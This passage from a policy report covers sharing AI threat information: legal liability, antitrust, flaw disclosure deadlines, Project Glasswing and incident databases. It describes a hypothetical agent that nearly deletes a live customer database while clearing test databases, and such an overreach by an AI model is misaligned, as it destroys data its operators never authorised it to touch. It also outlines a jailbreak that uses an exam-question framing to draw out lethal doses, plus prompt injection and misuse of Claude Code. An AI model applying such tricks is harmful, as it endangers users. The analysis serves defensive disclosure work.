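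On 7 December, the White House told regulators to review their policies immediately and take lawful steps to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Over a year, agencies will propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). Companies will still have to fix the flaws they report. *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (The News International, 2026) calls the memo a temporary fix in case Congress lets the Act expire.

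The memo can replace only part of the Act's protection. A regulator can promise not to punish a company that comes forward, but it cannot order a court to dismiss a customer's lawsuit or stop a competitor from bringing an antitrust case. A later administration could also withdraw the promise. The memo is about cybersecurity, so it might not cover an AI developer's report that a model had given dangerous medical advice.

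A regulator has also asked for the kind of documents they worry about disclosing. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October. It was investigating possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

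The 2015 Act would give a developer limited help here. It restricts what regulators can do with an indicator that a company has given the government. It doesn't prevent the FTC from demanding the company's own copy, or the emails in which staff discussed it, and it specifically preserves legally compelled participation in federal investigations. A regulator could also use a clear three-page account of a model failure, written for other developers, more easily than thousands of lines of raw logs. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell the analyst to write less, or to share the information by phone.

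That is a real drawback of sharing, but the FTC has good reason to want such documents. If a developer tells parents that its chatbot will not discuss self-harm with children, and its internal reports show that the chatbot often does, those reports may be the best evidence that the developer misled them. A rule that kept the reports from the FTC because the developer had also sent them to an exchange would help it conceal the deception.

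### Antitrust between rival developers

The Justice Department prosecutes price fixing, bid rigging (competitors secretly arranging who will win a contract) and market allocation (dividing up customers or territories) as crimes, and does not have to prove intent to defraud. The department, the FTC and private companies can also bring civil cases over looser kinds of cooperation. Any meeting of six frontier developers therefore worries their lawyers, regardless of the agenda.

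In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The information is usually technical, such as a malware signature, and gives competitors little help in coordinating prices. Later that year, the Justice Department told the security firm CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge the company's planned sharing platform. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors but did not withdraw the cybersecurity statement.

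The 2015 Act turned much of that reassurance into law for cyber threat indicators. Its exemption does not permit price fixing, market allocation, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. The 2014 statement was not written for AI developers, but they have to rely on its reasoning for jailbreaks and model failures that fall outside the Act's definition of an indicator.

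Under that reasoning, most technical warnings should carry little legal risk. A jailbreak and its test results reveal little about a developer's future prices. Information about dangerous capabilities is riskier, because competitors may learn from a report on an unreleased model what it can do and when it will be ready. A list of accounts banned for distillation could also resemble a customer list, especially if it includes legitimate businesses that bought access through the same reseller. The host can reduce both risks by removing release dates and listing only accounts for which the sender has specific evidence of abuse.

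Developers take on more legal risk when they make decisions together than when they share facts. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a fraudulent reseller, and OpenAI investigates and bans it, each company has made its own choice. But if six developers vote to cut the reseller off, the reseller can accuse them of a boycott. An agreement to delay new models until everyone has fixed a shared weakness might well make the public safer, but it would also restrict what customers could buy, and nothing in the Act clearly permits it. Developers that want such an agreement should ask Congress or the antitrust agencies first.

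An AI exchange could describe its plans to the Justice Department and request a letter like CyberPoint's. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, and the department could change its position, but lawyers would have more specific guidance than a twelve-year-old statement about malware.

### Private meetings with officials

Companies that meet officials as a group face a different transparency rule. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires committees that advise the government to hold open meetings and make their records available. This is a problem when the subject is an unrepaired flaw in a power company's systems. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security used a legal power to exempt a new framework, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), from the act so that industry councils could talk to officials in private.

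The Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025, and its replacement is ANCHOR-CI. A lawyer for an AI developer would need to check whether the new framework's exemption from open-meeting rules covers the working groups in which technical staff talk, and whether AI developers can join at all, since the government does not treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Even a full exemption would not protect a company from lawsuits over what it said in meetings. The company would still need protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 or another statute.

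### Protection without excusing negligence

Legal protection goes too far if it shields a company from liability for the incident it reports. Suppose a developer leaves customers' API keys in a public file, criminals use them to steal from people, and the developer promptly reports the incident to an exchange. The report should not bar the victims from suing. Under the 2015 Act it would not, because the Act protects the sharing but leaves the company liable for its carelessness. The December memo could lead to broader protection. Stan writes that a company reporting an incident could receive protection from legal exposure "arising from it", which might include liability for the incident itself.

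Broad immunity would be especially risky for AI because the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that make developers pay for the harm their models do to others. Removing that threat might lead to more reports but also more incidents.

Other industries have narrower legal protections. Under a 2005 US law on patient safety, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a specialist organisation. That analysis is generally privileged, but the patient's medical record is not, so the patient can still use the record in court. The AI equivalent would protect a report written for an exchange while leaving the prompts, model outputs and system logs available to courts and regulators. A company could then write frankly but couldn't hide the underlying evidence by attaching it to a report.

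In the US, pilots who report a mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if the violation was inadvertent, they reported it within ten days, and they have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Large AI companies would need somewhat different conditions, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users will have repeated incidents even if it is careful. It would be fairer to withdraw protection when a company fails to fix a known flaw by an agreed date, or when the same flaw causes harm again, than to require a clean record.

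These designs would remove some of the lawyer's reasons for stopping the analyst in the bank case from sharing her warning. Nobody could use the warning against the developer, and the suspect could not sue merely because she had shared it in good faith. The victims could still obtain the account logs and ask why the developer had not called the bank when it knew the bank's name.

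## Receiving flaw reports from outside researchers

Unlike the analyst in the bank case, an academic or hobbyist who finds a weakness in an AI model often has no employer or company lawyer. Software companies have handled reports from such people for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the product's maker and publishes it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. AI developers have adopted this procedure, but it suits their apps and websites better than their models.

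### From discovery to publication

In 2026, an Anthropic model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank page would have looked genuine to customers. A flaw like this normally goes through six steps:

1. The finder works out how to trigger the flaw and what an attacker could gain from it.
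2. The finder sends the vendor a private report with instructions for reproducing it.
3. The vendor reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes, tests and releases a repair, or patch.
5. An authorised body gives the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194.
6. The vendor or the finder publishes, often holding back the full technical details until users have had time to install the patch.

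If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator looks for someone at the vendor who will take the report. When several vendors use the same faulty code, it also tries to get them to agree on one publication date. It can't force vendors to fix the flaw, so its main leverage is the prospect of publication.

A CVE number lets a hospital, a security firm and a software maker know that they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE runs the CVE catalogue with funding from the agency CISA, and many companies, including OpenAI, are authorized to number flaws in their own products. OpenAI often reserves a number as soon as it confirms a flaw and keeps the number private until disclosure.

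The catalogue nearly lost its funding in April 2025. The Record reported that CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE was about to run out, with an option to extend it to March 2026. CISA took up the option at the last minute. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* describes organisations that people were already setting up to replace the catalogue.

The programme's funding now looks safer. Its board was told in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO article reproduced on longform.social. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. The amendment would also create a 15-member board to set the programme's priorities, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The European Union's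 cybersecurity agency has also begun appointing numbering bodies, which makes the system less dependent on the US government but makes it more likely that two bodies will number the same flaw.

The volume of new CVE entries is now the greater strain. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, with AI-assisted research driving the growth. NIST runs a separate database that adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries. Its backlog had grown from about 13,000 entries to over 27,000 by June, according to *Policy Pulse*. In September, CISA published a plan to improve CVE records. Experts told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that they were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement.

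### The 90-day deadline

Without a deadline, a vendor could leave a flaw unrepaired for years while asking the finder to stay quiet. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets the best-known deadline, which gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor meets the deadline, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can update.

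In July 2025, Project Zero added an early public notice because a patch may take a long time to reach the people who need it (Willis, 2025). A chip maker can repair a driver, for example, but the phone companies that use the chip may take months to include the repair in their own updates. Project Zero now announces within about a week of each report which vendor received it, which product is affected and when the 90 days end, but gives no technical details. A phone company can then ask its supplier about the patch, and the public can see whether one arrives.

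Google Project Zero was still using a 90-day deadline in November 2026. Its *Reporting Transparency* lists several reports sent to Apple on 30 October with deadlines on 28 January 2027.

### Why AI flaws don't fit

Suppose a researcher discovers that a model will list fatal doses of common medicines about one time in twenty if the request looks like a pharmacy exam question. The model's safeguards should block such requests.

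The developer may fail to confirm the flaw, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt draws out an answer the model should refuse to give 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing only refusals, and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. A user who tries it 45 times has a 90% chance of getting the answer at least once.

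The flaw is also harder to repair than one in ordinary software, where an engineer can often find the faulty line and change it. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but a filter strict enough to stop the trick may also block real pharmacy students, and a slightly different exam question may get past it. Testing the repair also takes longer, because the developer would need about 300 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the trick now works less than 1% of the time.

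A technique that exploits a flaw in one company's model may also work on other companies' models, so publishing it after the first developer's repair could expose the other companies' users. The severity of a flaw depends on the product in which the model is used. The same answer might be appropriate in a reference tool for hospital pharmacists and very dangerous in a companion app for teenagers, and the developer may not know about either product.

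There is also no catalogue that would clearly give the flaw a number. The CVE programme numbers flaws in software built around a model. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page includes CVE-2024-3303, which let an attacker use prompt injection to extract private information from GitLab, a service for managing code. GitLab could name the affected versions and release fixed ones. An AI working group within the programme has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get numbers, and CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record its view that most problems are in applications of models.

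Nvidia argues that CVE numbers should generally stay with applications and frameworks. It says tendencies such as bias or memorising training data are statistical properties of a model, which application designers have to manage. Nvidia would benefit from a rule that kept its own open models out of the catalogue, but its technical argument is reasonable. Users rely on a CVE number to learn which version to replace, and for the pharmacy trick there may be no safe version. A shared name for the trick would still at least help developers avoid investigating it five times. A separate catalogue could provide that name and list the trick's success rate on each model instead of the affected versions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues similarly for a standard severity score, on the grounds that nobody will ever fully solve jailbreaks and companies need to know which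 to deal with first.

### Standard reports, safe harbour and a shared centre

Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including security researchers and lawyers, proposed a three-part remedy in their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The pharmacy case shows what each part would do.

The researcher would first fill in a standard flaw report, and agreed rules would govern the testing. A useful report on a model would include the number of attempts as well as successes, so that an engineer who tries to reproduce the flaw and gets twenty refusals knows that it may still exist.

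Developers would also promise legal safe harbour, agreeing not to take legal action against a researcher who tested in good faith and followed the rules. A researcher who deliberately makes a model break its rules is probably violating the terms of service, and may fear a lawsuit. Losing the account is a more ordinary risk, because automated filters can't easily tell a researcher repeating the pharmacy prompt 45 times from someone who wants the answer. A promise not to sue is of limited use if the developer bans the account before the testing is finished.

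Criminals could abuse this protection by claiming to be testing defences, as the espionage group that used Claude Code did. A developer could reasonably limit safe harbour to people who register beforehand, attack only their own accounts and report what they find within a few days. Registration would deter some researchers who prefer to stay anonymous, but they could still report flaws without the protection.

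The last part is a shared centre that passes each report to every developer it may affect. At present, the researcher would have to find each company's form, accept its terms and explain the flaw again. With a centre, she would file one report, and the companies could agree on a publication date. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* was an early call for something similar, asking developers to disclose significant risks and remedies to one another.

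Such a centre would hold a growing collection of working jailbreaks and so would be an attractive target. It could reduce the danger by deleting the exact text of each jailbreak once the developers have received it. The Frontier Model Forum already connects six developers and would be the obvious body to distribute the reports, but outside researchers are not part of its agreement. CERT/CC has more experience with outside researchers, so it might deal with them while the Forum distributes the reports to its members.

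### What developers accept now

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws explicitly. Among companies that provide models, 8% lacked a channel. About 40% of all the companies ran a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports.

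The policies accepted some kinds of flaw far more often than others:

| Kind of flaw | How often in scope |
|---|---|
| Traditional security flaws | 90% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

Safe harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. But a clause that covers only research within the programme's scope would not protect someone testing jailbreaks if the policy excludes jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with public records of AI incidents, most of which involved unsafe content. Many companies therefore pay for reports of flaws they know how to repair but offer no clear way to report the problems that people record most often.

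Developers have practical reasons to limit which flaws qualify for a bounty. Paying for every hallucination would cost more than the programme could afford, and a jailbreak that works once in a thousand attempts may not be worth an engineer's time. A developer could still accept such reports without paying for them.

OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unsafe model behaviour from its policy on CVE numbers, and directs people to separate channels for AI safety. It also generally assigns no number to a flaw on its own servers, since users have nothing to install. That is sensible for ordinary software, but it means that many flaws in ChatGPT could appear and be fixed without a public record. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also gives separate addresses for reporting jailbreaks and security flaws. Its earlier disclosure programme, now closed, offered general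 safe harbour on the bounty platform HackerOne but left the field for AI research blank.

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask outside researchers to be more patient than Anthropic is with other vendors. OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw private while it works on a repair, and agrees on a publication date only after that. In its bug bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to stay silent until it has confirmed in writing. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it sets a deadline. A developer could fairly apply the same deadline to itself, at least for security flaws, and extend it for model flaws that need retraining.

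### Project Glasswing

Developers also send flaw reports to other companies, in larger numbers than any human research team could. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let selected organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly. Anthropic (2026) named launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over fifteen countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

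The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Until May, Anthropic's terms limited Project Glasswing partners' right to share their findings with anyone else. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, according to Quartz (2026), and Anthropic loosened the terms. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for the same change. A partner bank that finds a flaw in a widely used program can now warn a bank outside the project.

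Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

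The reported total consists of 1,862 findings that security firms had checked and 3,225 that Anthropic sent without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them. It is therefore not simply a subset of the confirmed total. Thousands of confirmed flaws were still unreported, although some were probably duplicates of known ones.

Outsiders have been critical. In June, the security company VulnCheck found ten flaws that were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a public relations success and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Later figures address some of this criticism. The security firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, and the dashboard now lists many of the flaws by name. But Anthropic pays those firms and sells the model. The patches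 are better evidence because the maintainers who wrote them had no reason to make Claude look good.

Anthropic also publishes a hash of the details of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it reveals a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the details have changed. The hash does not prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the dates come from the company's own records.

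### The maintainers' queue

Checking and repairing flaws now takes far longer than finding them. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws and about 6,000 that people had reviewed. By 2 November, the number of possible flaws had grown by almost 9,000 and the number reviewed by fewer than 400.

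Maintainers then face the same problem. Suppose a volunteer project receives three valid reports a week and can fix four. An AI company then starts scanning its code, and the number rises to twelve.

| | Reports a week | Repairs a week | Backlog after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI scanning | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| AI scanning, same maintainers | 12 | 4 | 103 |
| AI scanning, repairs twice as fast | 12 | 8 | 51 |
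| AI company sends only four a week | 4 | 4 | 0, with 103 waiting at the AI company |

If the maintainers work through the reports in order, each new one waits longer than the last. With four repairs a week, every report that arrives after day 15 would miss a 30-day deadline, and every report after day 45 would miss a 90-day one. Doubling the speed of repair would move the cutoff for the 30-day deadline from day 15 to day 60. Maintainers would deal with the worst flaws first, but they have to read all the reports to identify them.

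Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, and it now tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending a large batch. This eases the volunteers' workload, but the flaws remain in the software, where someone else's model may find them. Other projects want more reports. Mozilla, for example, encouraged Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without validating each one. In October, Anthropic opened a free scanning service for projects that want unreviewed findings. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports, and acknowledges that many do not.

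Money and staff make a large difference to how many flaws get repaired. Companies used a public Claude model to scan their own code and patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them by late May. Anthropic attributes much of the gap to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers and to the extra steps of coordinated disclosure. An AI company that wants open-source flaws repaired should pay for maintainers' time, or at least send a tested patch with every report. A patch written by a model saves some work, but a maintainer still has to check that it doesn't break anything.

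### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers less time. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, the 90-day disclosure deadline will fall to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for all others. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to go to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, down from 45. Flaws that attackers are already using will keep their seven-day deadline.

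Anthropic's reason is that other models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for three months. That is plausible, but the maintainers in the example would miss the new deadline within about two weeks. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* does offer a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, and more time for unusually complex repairs.

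Anthropic has not always kept to the longer, 90-day deadline. In November, it had still not published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. If Anthropic regularly lets the deadline pass, vendors will learn to ignore it.

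The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial of adapted rules, under which AI companies can assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find in other people's products. A person must validate each finding, and the company must check for duplicates and suggest a repair where it can. If the vendor has no numbering authority, the AI company can assign a number and publish the entry after 72 hours, provided nobody else has done so. It must still notify the vendor before disclosing the flaw. The programme's board was still discussing duplicates and credit in August.

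At a CVE conference in July, the researcher Jerry Gamblin argued that a longer catalogue shows people getting better at finding and documenting flaws, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). He is right that recording a flaw does not create it, but the maintainer still has to repair it, and participants at the same event reported sharply higher workloads.

AI developers should expect a similar surge of reports about their own models, because programs can generate jailbreaks as easily as they can search code. Anthropic's bounty programme already requires a working demonstration and closes AI-written reports that nobody has validated. A shared centre for AI flaws would need the same rules from the start. It could also test each jailbreak automatically and forward only those that work, so engineers can spend their time on repairs.

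## Recording incidents and near misses

An incident record describes something that went wrong, or nearly went wrong, with an AI system, whereas a flaw report describes a potential problem. Several organisations keep incident records, but most compile them from news stories, which limits their use to developers and security teams.

### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of harms and near harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of them send in articles they come across by chance, so the collection depends heavily on what a small group of people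 reads.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, fully automates its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software gathers clusters of news articles, and a language model sorts them. An event counts as an incident if AI has led to harm and as a hazard if it plausibly could.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and uses a language model to label their cause, type and severity, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same events twice.

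MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues, runs a private scheme called AI Incident Sharing, which accepts reports of attacks and accidents (MITRE, 2024). IT Brew (2024) reports that an organisation that submits an incident gets access to anonymised records from the others, which discourages free-riding. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) mostly lists weaknesses and general ways AI systems fail.

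| Collection | What it counts | Who supplies entries | Who checks them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Harms and near harms | Anyone | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1828 (16 November 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Software | A language model | About 19,565 (3 December 2026) |
| MIT tracker | AIID incidents, with labels added | The AIID | A language model, with spot checks by people | 1,600 (18 November 2026) |
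| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Attacks and accidents | Organisations that join | MITRE | No published total |
| AVID | Weaknesses and failure modes | Contributors | Its editors | About 40 (January 2025) |

The AIID's highest incident number is probably close to its total number of incidents, though not exact. In spring 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents and its numbering had reached about 1,470. AVID's figure comes from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) and may be well out of date.

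Journalists mostly use the AIID to show that harm from AI is rising. In TIME, Booth (2026) reported that incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Companies can use the database to check a planned product against past failures. Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the AIID, has a language model write a short statement of what each system in the database was for, then looks for the statements closest to a customer's plan. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) explain in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* that searching by the model's name works badly because a popular model's incidents come from many unrelated uses, and the most relevant failure may involve a different model.

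### How two trackers count the same harm

Mengesha and colleagues searched both large trackers for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user to self-harm or failed to discourage it. They also estimated how many such conversations actually took place.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
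| Estimated conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a death, a lawsuit six months later and a settlement the following year can become three entries. The software also picks up general articles about the dangers of chatbots. After Mengesha and colleagues removed the duplicates and general articles, only three of the 77 entries for 2025 remained. The AIID's 12 entries included six individual cases, twice as many. The comparison is not exact, because the searches used different filters.

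The estimate in the last row of the table is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. If it is about right, conversations about self-harm tripled while the harmful ones rose by a factor of only 1.7, so the average conversation about self-harm became safer. Someone who looked only at the OECD's count would have thought that harm had risen nearly tenfold.

### Why the public trackers make poor threat intelligence

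An incident has to pass six stages to appear in a public tracker. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell a person who will report it. The tracker's maintainers then have to find the report and judge it to be in scope. If half of the incidents that reached each stage got through it, fewer than 2% of all incidents would appear in the tracker.

Most problems that companies keep private don't reach incident databases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 2% of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) arose before a system's release. Developers surely find far more problems than that in testing, but journalists seldom hear of them.

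Much of what does get through is of little use to a security team. On 3 December 2026, the OECD monitor showed nine entries dated the day before. Five were warnings from officials or public figures, including Elon Musk on human extinction and the Greek prime minister on deepfakes. Two were about copyright, and one was about Chinese companies buying desktop graphics chips. The ninth was Microsoft's account of AI-assisted break-ins at an internet service provider, but reading Microsoft's report directly would have been more useful to a security team.

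Public records also arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AIID. The median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day, so speed depends heavily on how quickly the press takes an interest. Some incidents are added years later. The 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 include a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which followed a facial recognition match.

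The counts depend on how much attention incidents get as well as on how much harm occurs. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), the AIID's lead editor, describes searching Kosovo's local press after seeing reports of fake election videos, then working backwards through older stories. As a result, Kosovo became one of the largest clusters of the summer. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the growth in its total may come from growth in AI news.

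Abraham and colleagues tested the AIID against a rare source of better data, California's records of self-driving car collisions. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, along with the miles they drive. From 2019 to early 2025, the AIID recorded between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Shifting one series by a few months to allow for late reporting hardly raised it.

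Abraham and colleagues then used each series to classify every month by the stage the risk had reached, such as rare, rapidly expanding or under control. The classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The AIID was never meant to record every minor collision, so a gap in the totals is expected. The weak correlation is more worrying, because it means that a rise in the AIID's count is very weak evidence that collisions are rising.

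People still read the counts that way. In early 2026, the AIID's blog declared that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, cite the episode as a reason to be more careful with such declarations.

### Whether reviewers agree

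Two people who read the same incident reports may classify them differently. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten AIID incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on how risky European law would consider each system, scoring 0.56.

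Reviewers seem to agree more when the question is factual. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled what organisations did in response to incidents, and their agreement score was 0.76. It is easier to agree that a company withdrew a product than to agree, from a newspaper's description, on how badly the product hurt someone.

After the MIT researchers clarified their instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' final labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, partly because the reviewers' own agreement was low. But the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, and they plan a larger study. For now, an analyst who wants to know which incidents were severe should read the underlying reports.

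### What a useful record contains

Part of the trouble is that the collections were never designed to be combined. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AIID and AIAAIC, another public repository, use different data fields, and that some of their entries might not count as AI incidents under a stricter definition. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no agreed definition of an incident in July 2025.

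The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to make records comparable across countries and industries. Its 29 criteria cover the event, the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the AI system's data, model and task. Adoption is voluntary, and countries can adapt the framework to their own laws. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) credits the framework with starting work on formal incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and at the International Organization for Standardization.

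A common format makes incidents easier to count, but preventing a repeat takes more detail about how the failure happened. Suppose a software company asks an AI agent to delete some old test databases. The agent also selects a live customer database with a similar name and prepares to delete it. An engineer happens to be watching and stops it. Nobody is harmed, so journalists don't cover the event and public trackers don't record it.

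When an agent nearly deletes customer data, the record should include the model's version, instructions, tools and permissions, because other companies can't learn much from the bare fact of the near miss. The important detail in this case is that the agent was able to delete live databases. The record should also state what the system was for. Kornilova and colleagues found that incident reports generally leave this out. With these details, a hospital using a different agent to clear out old appointments could recognise the same danger.

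For a near miss, the record must also explain which safeguards failed and what prevented the harm, because a confirmation screen that worked is worth copying, while an engineer happening to glance at the right window was luck. The company should also record how many times the agent had done the task without trouble, since one mistake in ten attempts needs a different response from one in a million. The record should include the repair and whether anyone has tested it.

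*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some doubt about an incident's cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable. A good reporting form therefore allows gaps, as CISA's checklist does. Otherwise people will guess at the cause, and others may copy a fix for the wrong problem.

MITRE's format can already record some of this. MITRE (2024) built its records on STIX, the machine-readable threat format, and added fields for the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The scheme could suit private records, but it is hard to tell how much information it receives. MITRE (2026) thanked sixteen organisations, mainly banks, security firms and technology companies, for contributing to the wider project that produced the scheme. Microsoft was the only Frontier Model Forum member among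 them.

### How pilots report near misses

Aviation has the strongest model for collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and struck a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no routine way to warn TWA's.

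The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting the reports to NASA, which has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots. The FAA still pays for most of the programme, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

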